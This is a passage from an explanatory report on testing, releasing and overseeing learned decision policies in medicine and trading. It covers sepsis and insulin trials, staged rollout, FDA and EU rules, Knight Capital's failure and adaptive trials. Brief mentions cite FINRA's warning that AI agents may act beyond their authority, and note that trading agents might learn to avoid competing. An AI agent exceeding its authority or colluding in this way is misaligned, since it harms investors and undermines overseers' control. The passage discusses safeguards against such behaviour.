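VASSPR may also have missed a real benefit. Suppose the lower threshold cut the odds of death by 19%, as in OVISS, among the 70% or so of patients expected to reach a norepinephrine dose of 0.1. The rest would get the same treatment under either strategy. Overall mortality would fall by about 3.5 percentage points, and a trial of 3,959 patients would have roughly a 65% chance of detecting that, ignoring differences between hospitals. If doctors' choices meant that only half of those 70% got different treatment, mortality would fall by less than two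 points and the chance of detecting it would be about 20%.

The number of patients who received vasopressin under each threshold, and the dose at which they started it, matter as much as the two death rates, because a null result is much more informative if treatment differed widely between the groups.

### What a direct test of the OVISS rule would need

A direct test would randomly assign patients or hospitals to a frozen version of the rule, to usual care, or to a simple low threshold for starting vasopressin. If usual care were the only comparison, it would be unclear whether a benefit came from earlier vasopressin, the rule's choice of patients, or extra attention. The threshold group would help to separate these explanations.

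A trial of the learned vasopressin rule would need about 1,500 patients per group, according to the formula used earlier for comparing two death rates, with a death rate of 41% and an odds ratio of 0.81. If doctors' departures from the rule halved the difference in death rates, each group would need about 6,000. A trial comparing the rule with a simple threshold could need fewer patients if it randomized only when the two rules disagree, because a patient who would get vasopressin in the same hour under both adds nothing to the comparison.

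The software would also have to work with the data available at the bedside. The OVISS records average the measurements within each hour, which can't be done until the hour is over. A live version would have to use the previous hour's figures or recalculate as readings arrived, and either change could alter its recommendations. The team should first run the live version without showing its output to doctors, and compare that output with the original's.

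The rest of the design could follow VASSPR, which used default orders to bring the assigned threshold into routine care and had an independent board review safety every six months. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a smaller pilot designed by the Cleveland Clinic, with a planned 300 patients, in which software in the electronic record randomly assigns early or standard vasopressin. Its main aim is to show that the two groups start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. A trial of the OVISS rule should establish the same difference between its groups before it enrols thousands of people.

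### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports ARISE FLUIDS, a trial that tested a shift in that direction. The trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at 51 sites in three countries. The analysis included 963 of them, because the team did not obtain consent for the other 37.

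All patients had already received at least a litre of fluid in the emergency department or on the way there. In the vasopressor group, staff then stopped using fluid to raise blood pressure and started a vasopressor at once, giving small extra amounts of fluid if needed. In the fluids group, staff gave as much as another litre in the first hour and added a vasopressor later if necessary. Staff followed the assigned approach for between 6 and 24 hours.

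| | Vasopressor group | Fluids group |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in 24 hours | 1,140 ml | 2,248 ml |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median time to starting it | 0.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The difference between the two groups in days alive and out of hospital was 0.0, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 2.7. The groups clearly received different treatment, so too similar care can't easily explain this result. The vasopressor group had fewer cases of fluid in the lungs, but staff knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have reported that complication more readily in the fluids group.

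Clinicians commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal objected that the main outcome can obscure a difference in deaths. Patients who die count as zero days, but only about 15% died, so the median falls among survivors and barely changes if a few more patients die. The relative risk of death by day 90 was 1.14 in the vasopressor group (interval 0.85 to 1.54), so the data are compatible with anything from 15% fewer deaths to 54% more. One commentator suggested that early fluid may offer a better chance of survival, which is possible, but these numbers don't establish it.

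Even the favourable end of that interval is far from the reduction of about 90% in deaths implied by the AI Clinician's retrospective score. A general move towards giving less fluid and starting vasopressors earlier would not produce a reduction anywhere near that large. CLOVERS, an earlier trial of restricted fluids, also found no survival benefit.

ARISE FLUIDS did not test the AI Clinician, which tailored its doses to each patient. Peake and colleagues compared two broad approaches during the first day, mostly in people who had just arrived at hospital, and excluded anyone who had already received more than two litres of fluid. The AI Clinician's choices for individual patients could still be better than either approach. But its supporters can no longer cite the overall direction of its advice as a likely source of benefit, and would need a trial of the policy itself to show that it helps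 patients.

### Insulin doses chosen by a learned system

Insulin dosing is easier to test than sepsis treatment. Blood glucose responds within hours, sensors can measure it continuously, and staff can usually correct low glucose with sugar. A trial that compares glucose levels under two ways of choosing doses therefore needs far fewer patients than one that compares death rates.

Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained an insulin-dosing system, RL-DITR, on hospital records. The system learned a model of how patients' glucose responds to insulin, then improved its dosing policy by trying doses on that model, so any exploration took place in simulation. In a small trial, 16 hospital patients received treatment guided by the system, and their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had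 no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway, so the result mainly shows that the system was practical to use.

*Real-Time AI–Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Zhen Ying and colleagues, 2025), a later randomized trial by several of the same researchers, compared insulin doses from an AI system with doses from senior physicians in 149 hospital patients. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the physicians. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 3 percentage points worse with the system to 8 points better, which met the trial's standard for showing that the system was not appreciably worse.

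This trial provides more direct evidence than either sepsis policy has, because patients received the system's own doses and were compared with a randomly chosen group. The evidence covers only glucose control during a hospital stay. About 75 patients were on the system, so even if none had severe low blood sugar, the true rate could still be as high as 4%. Matching senior physicians could be valuable in a hospital that has few of them, but it isn't evidence that the system finds better doses than specialists do.

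A hospital considering such a system should ask what data the developers trained the tested version on, and whether they changed it during the trial. If they did, the trial result is an average over several versions, and the version on sale may perform differently. Most other learned dosing rules have no trial results.

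## Releasing, limiting and updating a fixed policy

A trial or a backtest gives evidence about one version of a policy. To rely on that evidence, a hospital or trading firm has to release that same version, expose few patients or little money to it at first, and control every later change.

| Step | Hospital | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and record | Store the policy, the code that prepares its inputs, the dose limits and the approver's name | Store the same items, with order limits and the version of every connected program |
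| Run silently | Calculate doses for current patients without showing them to staff | Calculate orders from live prices without sending them |
| Expose a little | Show the advice for a few patients on one ward, with a doctor deciding each dose | Send a small share of orders, at small sizes |
| Widen | Add patients, then wards, if results meet criteria written beforehand | Add orders, then larger ones, on the same condition |
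| Monitor | Watch doses, outcomes, overrides and missing data | Watch costs, positions, cancellations and rejected orders |
| Stop | Return to usual care without interrupting infusions | Block new orders, cancel waiting ones and put a trader in charge of what is left |

The hospital column follows the upper part of an "evidence ladder" that Zhao proposes for reinforcement learning in healthcare. Its six rungs are defining the decision, checking what can be learned from the records, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study and monitoring after launch. On the fifth rung, Zhao proposes that teams move from simulation and tests at other hospitals to silent running, then limited advice, then a controlled study, as far as the risk permits. Teams should also name the highest rung they have reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation result for clinical evidence.

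### From silent running to full use

The frozen version has to include a definition of every input and its units, along with the policy itself. If a policy learned from lactate readings in millimoles per litre and the laboratory switches to milligrams per decilitre, a normal reading of 2 becomes 18, and the unchanged policy treats a healthy result as a sign of severe shock.

Dose limits belong in separate code that can block the policy's output. Zhao warns against expressing absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a learning program can offset a penalty with a gain elsewhere.

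A silent run reveals missing inputs, slow calculations and strange recommendations. Suppose a hospital treats 40 sepsis patients a month and the policy makes 12 recommendations for each. If doctors review all 480 recommendations and find none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as 0.6%. That figure holds only if the recommendations are independent, but a policy that misreads a patient may do so all 12 times. If the sample is taken to be 40 patients instead of 480 recommendations, the policy could still give dangerous advice for up to 7% of patients. Since staff don't act on the advice, a silent run also cannot show whether patients would do better with it.

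On a trading desk, the silent run is the paper trading described earlier. Live trading comes next, and Zhu and Cai note that even an audited live record covers only the size and period observed. A desk that has succeeded with small orders therefore needs new evidence before it sends large ones.

The first live stage can detect only large errors. Suppose a desk gives a new selling policy 100 orders, chosen at random, and compares their average cost with that of a much larger number of orders under the old policy. If the cost of one order has a standard deviation of 0.20%, as in the earlier example, and the desk accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has about a 91% chance of detecting that the new policy costs 0.06% more. It has only a 13% chance of detecting an extra 0.01%. Passing this stage is a reason to run the next one, but it is little evidence that the new policy is better.

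Monitoring should cover the policy's recommendations as well as patients' outcomes, because a change in recommendations shows up sooner. If a policy recommended a vasopressor in 30% of decisions during testing and recommends one in 45% after launch, staff could notice within weeks, long before they have 90-day death rates. Zhao's list also includes results for subgroups, clinicians' overrides and changes in data quality. A material shift in any of these should lead to review, rollback or a new study. The alarms described earlier for a fixed policy's results can trigger that review.

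A team should decide beforehand who may stop the policy, including overnight, and what happens next. When someone stops a vasopressor policy, the infusion must keep running and should stay at its current rate while a doctor takes over.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

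The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The short list probably protects patients more than the reviews do, since it applies to every prescription and doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing a problem.

A mistake that affects one patient in 200 has roughly a 39% chance of occurring at least once among the first 100 patients and a 92% chance among the first 500. If the physician then checked 20 prescriptions a week, such a mistake would appear in the sample about once every ten weeks. The reviews would find it only if the physician recognised it as a mistake. This schedule seems reasonable for skin creams, but it would be far too loose for vasopressors, because the patient may die before the review.

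The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from launch and states that it is not an endorsement by the state. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's output. It must follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal, and the company, the policy office and the state's licensing division must all sign any amendment to the proposal.

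That last condition is a form of change control, but its strength depends on how closely the proposal specifies the software. If the proposal describes only the service, the company might retrain the model without amending it, and the patients counted in the early stages would then have tested a different version from the one in use.

### Planned changes under FDA rules

Medical software is *locked* if it changes only when its maker installs a new version. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule protects patients from untested versions, but it keeps an outdated version in use while the maker prepares an application.

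In December 2022, Congress created a way to approve certain changes in advance, the *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. The guidance itself isn't binding, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker has to follow it. A plan has three parts:

- A description of each planned change, including how often updates will come, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will get the same update.
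- A protocol for making and testing each change. It covers the collection of new data, retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, with the steps that will reduce the risks.

The maker can then carry out a listed change without a new submission if it follows the protocol exactly. It usually needs a new submission for a change outside the plan, or for a listed change that it tests differently from the protocol. The device must keep its intended use. The table summarises some of the FDA's hypothetical examples.

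| Software | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms without losing too much sensitivity | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Adviser on ventilator settings | Retraining for a named group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |
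| Skin-lesion analyser | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software to patients |

The FDA doesn't limit plans to locked software. Updates may be yearly or less frequent, or the software may update itself continuously. For automatic updates, the agency suggests that makers set clear boundaries on what can change and discuss the plan early with FDA reviewers. A learning agent could therefore qualify in principle, but its maker would have to specify in advance how much the policy may change and how the software will test each change.

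In the monitor example, the retrained version may lose some sensitivity, within a set margin, but the maker has to compare it with the original device. This prevents a slow decline. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, five updates could lower sensitivity from 95% to 85% without failing a test.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the update procedure should include monitoring in real use and criteria for returning to an earlier version. Makers should use labels to tell users that the device has a plan and, with each update, what has changed. A maker that departs from its plan risks having the device treated as adulterated or misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

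These plans suit detection software better than treatment policies. A maker can test a retrained monitor on stored recordings in which experts have marked each episode of instability. For vasopressor dosing, stored records show only the result of the dose a doctor chose, not which dose was right. A harmful update could meet a pass mark based on off-policy evaluation, for the same reasons that affected the retrospective sepsis results. In the FDA's ventilator example, the maker collects new clinical data and checks outcomes and adverse events before release. A dosing policy would need at least that, and an update that changes many patients' treatment may need another trial.

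### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes in what it calls high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

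Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn in use, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A statement that the system will improve with experience is unlikely to meet that condition, but a stated range of dose adjustments, with tests and limits, might.

Under Article 15, providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased output affects what it learns from later. Suppose a dosing system wrongly advises less fluid for older patients and doctors follow the advice. The next records will contain few older patients who received more fluid, so they will provide little evidence for correcting the error. One partial remedy is to record the system's advice, the doctor's decision and the dose given, so that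 whoever retrains the system can tell them apart.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted an amendment that postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2028 for a second group. The second group is AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it included most medical devices that use AI. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to rely more on the medical device rules for these devices, so a manufacturer should check which regime will apply to it.

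The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and argues that its main effect is delay. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Because of the delay, a hospital can't yet treat compliance with the Act as a sign that anyone has checked how a dosing system will change.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not executing trades. European trading agents therefore fall mainly under financial rules, which are older and already in force.

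### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The clearest evidence that those rules are needed comes from a failure that involved no learning software. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

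Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, engineers moved Power Peg's counter to another part of the program and did not retest it.

In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would switch on the new code instead.

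| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician misses one of the eight, and nobody checks. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins sending e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 before the market opens, but nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Seven servers handle the new orders correctly. The eighth runs Power Peg and keeps sending orders after customers' orders are complete. |
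| Soon after the opening | Senior staff see large positions building up in an internal account. They can't quickly tell where the positions come from. |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers then start running Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders. |

The router had turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The trades also affected other investors, since in 37 stocks Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

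The internal account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. If the router had stopped there and Knight had lost the same proportion of the position, the loss would have been about $140,000. Instead, the firm relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

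Knight had installed the code in stages, but this tested very little because the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, and the servers had no live orders of the new kind to process before then. A staged release gives evidence only about situations that arise during it. A hospital could make the same mistake by trying a sepsis policy for a quiet month on a ward with few cases of severe shock.

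The attempted rollback made matters worse because the old software could no longer safely process incoming orders that carried the new flag. A team should test a rollback with current inputs before it needs one.

Knight's router did not explore or learn, so freezing the program would not have helped, and the case cannot be used to estimate how often learning agents fail. It does show that a fixed program can behave in untested ways when the meaning of an input changes, and how much a firm can lose while people look for the cause.

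### Trading rules in Europe and the United States

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule. The European Union's counterpart for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has applied since 2018.

| | EU: RTS 6 | US: Rule 15c3-5 |
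|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test in an environment separate from live trading, before first use and before a substantial update | No set procedure for testing an algorithm |
| First live use | Limit the instruments, venues, positions, and the price, value and number of orders | No set stages |
| Limits on orders | Price ranges, maximum order values and volumes, and a cap on messages | Block orders above credit or capital thresholds, and those with signs of a wrong price, wrong size or duplication |
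| Repeated actions | Disable the system after a set number of repeats until a person restarts it | Covered only as duplicate orders |
| Emergency stop | A *kill function* that can cancel all unfilled orders at once | No named kill function |
| Review | Assess and validate the systems every year | Review the controls every year, with certification by the chief executive |

RTS 6 also requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made about 7,000 trades in that time. The order limits matter more than the alerts because the computer applies them before an order leaves the firm.

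The European rules fit frozen policies better than learning ones. A firm can test version 12 of a selling policy, release it under low limits and test version 13 before switching to it. If an agent adjusts its policy after every trade, it is hard to say when a substantial update has happened. RTS 6 does not forbid learning in live use, but a firm would need a convincing way to decide when an update is substantial, such as a limit on how far the policy can change before someone tests it again.

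Britain kept a version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In August 2025, its Financial Conduct Authority published a review of controls at firms that trade with their own money. The regulator found improvement since its previous review in 2018, but it also found incomplete documentation and, at some firms, compliance staff who lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people building the algorithms. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets.

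### Losses that stay within the limits

Caps and kill switches work best against behaviour that is obviously abnormal. Suppose a new selling policy costs 0.01% more than the old one, on a desk that handles 100 orders a day of $10 million each. The desk loses an extra $100,000 a day, or about $25 million a year, but the size and price of each order are normal, so no limit on single orders is triggered. To detect the loss, the firm has to compare the new policy's average cost with that of another policy, preferably one that handles a random share of the orders.

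A medical dose limit has the same weakness. A policy could raise the death rate from 20% to 22% while using only doses that doctors give every day. Limiting total fluid as well as each dose would catch one kind of bad sequence, but it wouldn't show that a patient needed the opposite treatment. An order limit also wouldn't reveal that two trading agents had learned to hold back from competing, since holding back makes their orders smaller.

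A kill function also stops new actions but does not undo old ones. After Knight stopped its router, it still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales. In the earlier sell order, stopping the agent after ten minutes leaves perhaps two-thirds of the shares unsold, and a person or a simpler program has to sell them. Stopping too readily is also risky, particularly on a volatile day, when many firms' limits may trigger at once and buyers may disappear.

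### Do clinicians notice bad advice?

In medicine, the last safeguard is usually a doctor who can reject the policy's advice. This works only if the doctor can recognise a bad recommendation and has time to think about it.

In the 2023 prescribing experiment, in which the AI Clinician's suggestions shifted intensive care doctors' fluid doses, Nagendran and colleagues also tested whether explanations made a difference. They showed some of the suggestions with a display of which patient measurements had mattered most. Doses shifted by about the same amount with or without the display, and doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the suggestions more closely than others did.

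The experiment could not show how often doctors accepted wrong advice, because nobody knows the right dose for a patient with sepsis. Nagendran and colleagues point to studies of diagnosis, where researchers can deliberately include wrong advice. In one of them, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

Later studies also used deliberate errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Explanations that should have exposed the bias did not significantly help. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those shown a language model's recommendations with errors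 planted in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those shown recommendations without the errors.

Intensive care doctors may do better when advice is plainly dangerous. In 2024, some of the AI Clinician researchers tracked the eye movements of 19 doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. They did not look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, so the explanations probably didn't help them decide. Treating one patient in a simulated ward, with observers present, is also less demanding than working a night shift.

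The difference between these results matters when releasing a policy. Suppose a hospital gets 480 recommendations a month from a policy, and 1% of them, or about five, are dangerous. If doctors catch 90% of the dangerous ones, about one reaches a patient every two months, compared with about four every month if they catch 10%.

A hospital can measure how often its own staff catch bad recommendations by mixing some with good ones in simulated cases, before real patients depend on the result. The bad recommendations should include plausible errors, such as a moderate dose for a patient who needs none, as well as absurd ones. Asking doctors whether they feel confident of spotting mistakes can't replace this test, because their ratings of the explanations matched their behaviour poorly. The hospital should also repeat the test some months after launch, because doctors who have seen hundreds of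 good recommendations may check the next one less carefully.

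## What a fixed policy costs, and how to experiment within limits

A fixed policy avoids the harm that experiments can cause, but it keeps any errors it had when the team released it. Order limits and careful reviewers can stop the policy from doing something abnormal, but they can't correct a mistake that looks like ordinary practice. Such mistakes are easy to overlook because nobody records which patients would have lived under a different rule.

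### Two errors in ordinary care

Doctors in the 1980s who gave heart-rhythm drugs to survivors of heart attacks were in effect following a fixed policy. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), described earlier, showed that two of the drugs it tested raised deaths. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers randomized only the 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients who had responded to one of the drugs, so the treatment seemed to work for every patient in the comparison.

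By the final count, those two drugs had caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for about ten months. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, both from irregular heartbeats (43 against 16), which the drugs suppressed, and from other heart problems (17 against 5).

A clinic that learned passively would probably have missed this. Its policy would have looked successful if it tracked irregular heartbeats. If it tracked deaths instead, it would have seen about 8% of patients die within ten months, which is not surprising after a heart attack, and only the comparison with the placebo group showed that this rate was too high.

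RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, found an error in the opposite direction. Many guidelines advised against steroids for these patients, although as many as half received them in some hospitals (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). Between 19 March and 8 June 2020, the trial randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and 4,321 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual care group had died. The effect depended on how much help patients needed with breathing.

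| Breathing support at the start | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

A policy of giving steroids to no one would have led to about one extra death for every eight patients on ventilators. Giving them to everyone might have harmed the patients who needed no oxygen, though the apparent harm could be due to chance. Hospitals already had records of patients treated with and without steroids, but doctors may well have given steroids to sicker patients, so a program learning from those records could easily have reached the wrong answer.

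### Trading patterns that fade

A trading policy that is right when a firm adopts it can become wrong later. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) followed 97 variables that researchers had found to predict share returns. Portfolios based on them earned 26% less outside the period originally studied, and 58% less after publication. With these average declines, a pattern that earned 10% a year in the original data would earn 7.4% outside that period and 4.2% after publication.

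McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, which selects patterns that looked good partly by luck. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. The declines were larger for patterns with higher original returns, so a firm that freezes the policy with the best backtest should expect its returns to fall further below that backtest.

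These are averages for published patterns, and a firm's private ones may last longer. A firm can detect the decline by tracking its results, but this takes years for most investment policies and does not show what to trade instead. Exploration may find a new pattern, but it can't bring back profits that competitors have already taken.

### Trials with fixed odds

A randomized trial is exploration under rules set in advance. The odds of being assigned each treatment stay the same throughout, and doctors enrol only patients for whom there is equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. In RECOVERY, a patient stayed out of the dexamethasone comparison if a doctor thought they definitely needed the drug or definitely should not have it.

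RECOVERY was also a *platform trial*, which tests several treatments under one protocol and can drop or add treatments while it runs. Testing four drugs in separate trials takes eight groups of patients, while a platform trial needs five, because all four drugs share one usual-care group. RECOVERY stopped assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine and several other drugs, and later tested aspirin and an antibody treatment in the same hospitals.

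Neither design shows what to do when the first treatment fails. A *sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (SMART) randomizes patients again at each stage. William Pelham and colleagues (2016) used one with 146 children who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Each child started with either a low dose of medication or a short course of behavioural treatment. If the first treatment was not enough, the researchers randomized the child again, either to more of the same treatment or to both treatments together.

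One trial compares four fixed policies, made by combining two starting treatments with two second steps. Children who began with behavioural treatment broke fewer classroom rules by the end of the trial than those who began with the other treatment. The design suits decisions that come in a few clear stages. It would be much harder to use for a vasopressor dose that staff revise every few hours, because the number of possible dose sequences soon exceeds the number of patients.

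### Randomizing phone messages

A *micro-randomized trial* randomizes each person's treatment many times. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, is the best-known example. In its first trial, 44 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, if the person was available, the app had a 0.6 probability of sending a suggestion to be active. The researchers counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

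*The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports 6,179 randomized decisions from the 37 people whose data were usable. A conventional trial would have had 37 results. Results from the same person resemble each other, so the gain is smaller than it looks, but it is still large.

Rawat describes an analysis of these data which estimated that sending suggestions only when people were at home or at work produced about 55 more steps per half hour than sending none, or 22% of the average of 248. The effect of a suggestion also shrank over the weeks, so a team that measured it in the first week and then froze the policy would have overestimated its later effect.

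The method works because the effect of a suggestion shows within half an hour and an unhelpful one does little harm. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that HeartSteps must still limit its exploration, because too many suggestions become a burden and people stop using the app. Extra steps in half an hour also don't prove that anyone walks more over a year.

A later version for people recovering from heart disease takes the cautious approach of collecting data from random decisions before using a learning agent. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a three-month trial in which the team decides by coin toss, twice a day, whether to send an activity suggestion. The team uses the results to build a simulator and set the agent's starting estimates. The agent will make those decisions in a further trial.

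### What two learning systems achieved

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app whose policy changed every Sunday, shows what an agent can learn during a trial. Trella and colleagues examined 16 kinds of situation to test whether the agent had really learned when prompts help. For each, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation, then compared the agent's actual estimates with the simulated ones.

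The agent seems to have learned that a prompt helps in the evening if a person has been brushing poorly, has had few prompts and did not open the app the day before, and that a prompt does not help in the morning if a person brushes well and has had several prompts. In a third situation, the agent's estimate rose steadily in favour of prompting, but the simulations produced similar rises by chance. Someone looking only at the agent's estimates would have believed all three. This analysis doesn't show whether people brushed better than they would have under a fixed policy.

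The learning service went down for two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024, affecting 23 or 24 people each time. Prompts continued because, as a safeguard, the software sent each phone a schedule for the next 70 days, which the phone could use until a newer one arrived.

The timing of prompts was one part of Oralytics that stayed fixed, and many prompts came too late as a result. Participants gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the app sent prompts at those times for all 70 days. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found that when someone received a prompt and also brushed, the brushing came first 47.6% of the time.

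In the old data, only 42.5% of brushing sessions fell within three hours after the scheduled time. Moving every prompt about an hour earlier would have raised this to 46.5%, and a model that kept adjusting to each person's habits would have raised it to 52.4%. The fixed change would have achieved about 40% of the model's improvement without any learning during use. In a new trial that uses the adjusting model, 58.8% of sessions for the first 20 people fell within the three hours, compared with 48.8% for the times they had given. The model adapts only the timing of the prompts, and a coin toss determines whether each one is sent.

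Researchers have to randomize people between a learning system and a simpler one to find out whether the learning system works better. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. A learning agent chose daily text messages about walking for one group, another group received randomly chosen messages, and a control group received only a weekly question about mood. Over 24 weeks, estimated daily steps rose by 19% with the agent, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% in the control group.

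| Group | Steps at the start | Increase | Steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
| Control | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

The last column is the sum of the first two, and it makes the result much less impressive. The agent's group started lowest and finished only 46 steps a day ahead of the group with random messages. The agent also left out the motivational message on 9% of days, while the random system did so on 24%, so the agent's users received more messages. The trial is good evidence that a learning agent can run for months without obvious harm, but weaker evidence that the agent's learning made people walk more.

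### From Thompson to the ECMO trial

With fixed odds, some patients keep receiving the treatment that looks worse until the trial ends. In 1933, William R. Thompson proposed shifting the odds as results arrive, so that each patient's chance of getting a treatment matches the current probability that it is the better one. This method is now called *Thompson sampling*, and both Oralytics and the walking messages used a form of it. In medical trials, shifting the odds in response to results is called *response-adaptive randomization*.

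The most famous medical test of the idea took place in Michigan. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) adds oxygen to the blood outside the body so that damaged lungs can rest. *Extracorporeal circulation in neonatal respiratory failure* (1985) describes a trial in newborn babies with severe breathing failure that used a scheme called randomized play-the-winner. The scheme assigns each baby a treatment as if by drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The researchers then add a ball for the treatment the baby received if the baby survives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies.

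The first baby received ECMO and survived, which raised the chance of ECMO for the next baby from 1/2 to 2/3. The second baby received conventional care and died, which raised the chance to 3/4. Every later baby received ECMO, and all 11 babies who received it survived.

Thompson's rule would have shifted toward ECMO faster. If it had started with no information about either treatment, it would have given the third baby an 83% chance of ECMO, and the chance would have risen to 99% after all 12 results.

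#### The case for shifting the odds

An equal split would have put about six babies on conventional care instead of one. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* cites a review of four trials in which 77% of newborns survived with ECMO and 44% without it. At those rates, moving five babies from conventional care to ECMO would save one or two of them.

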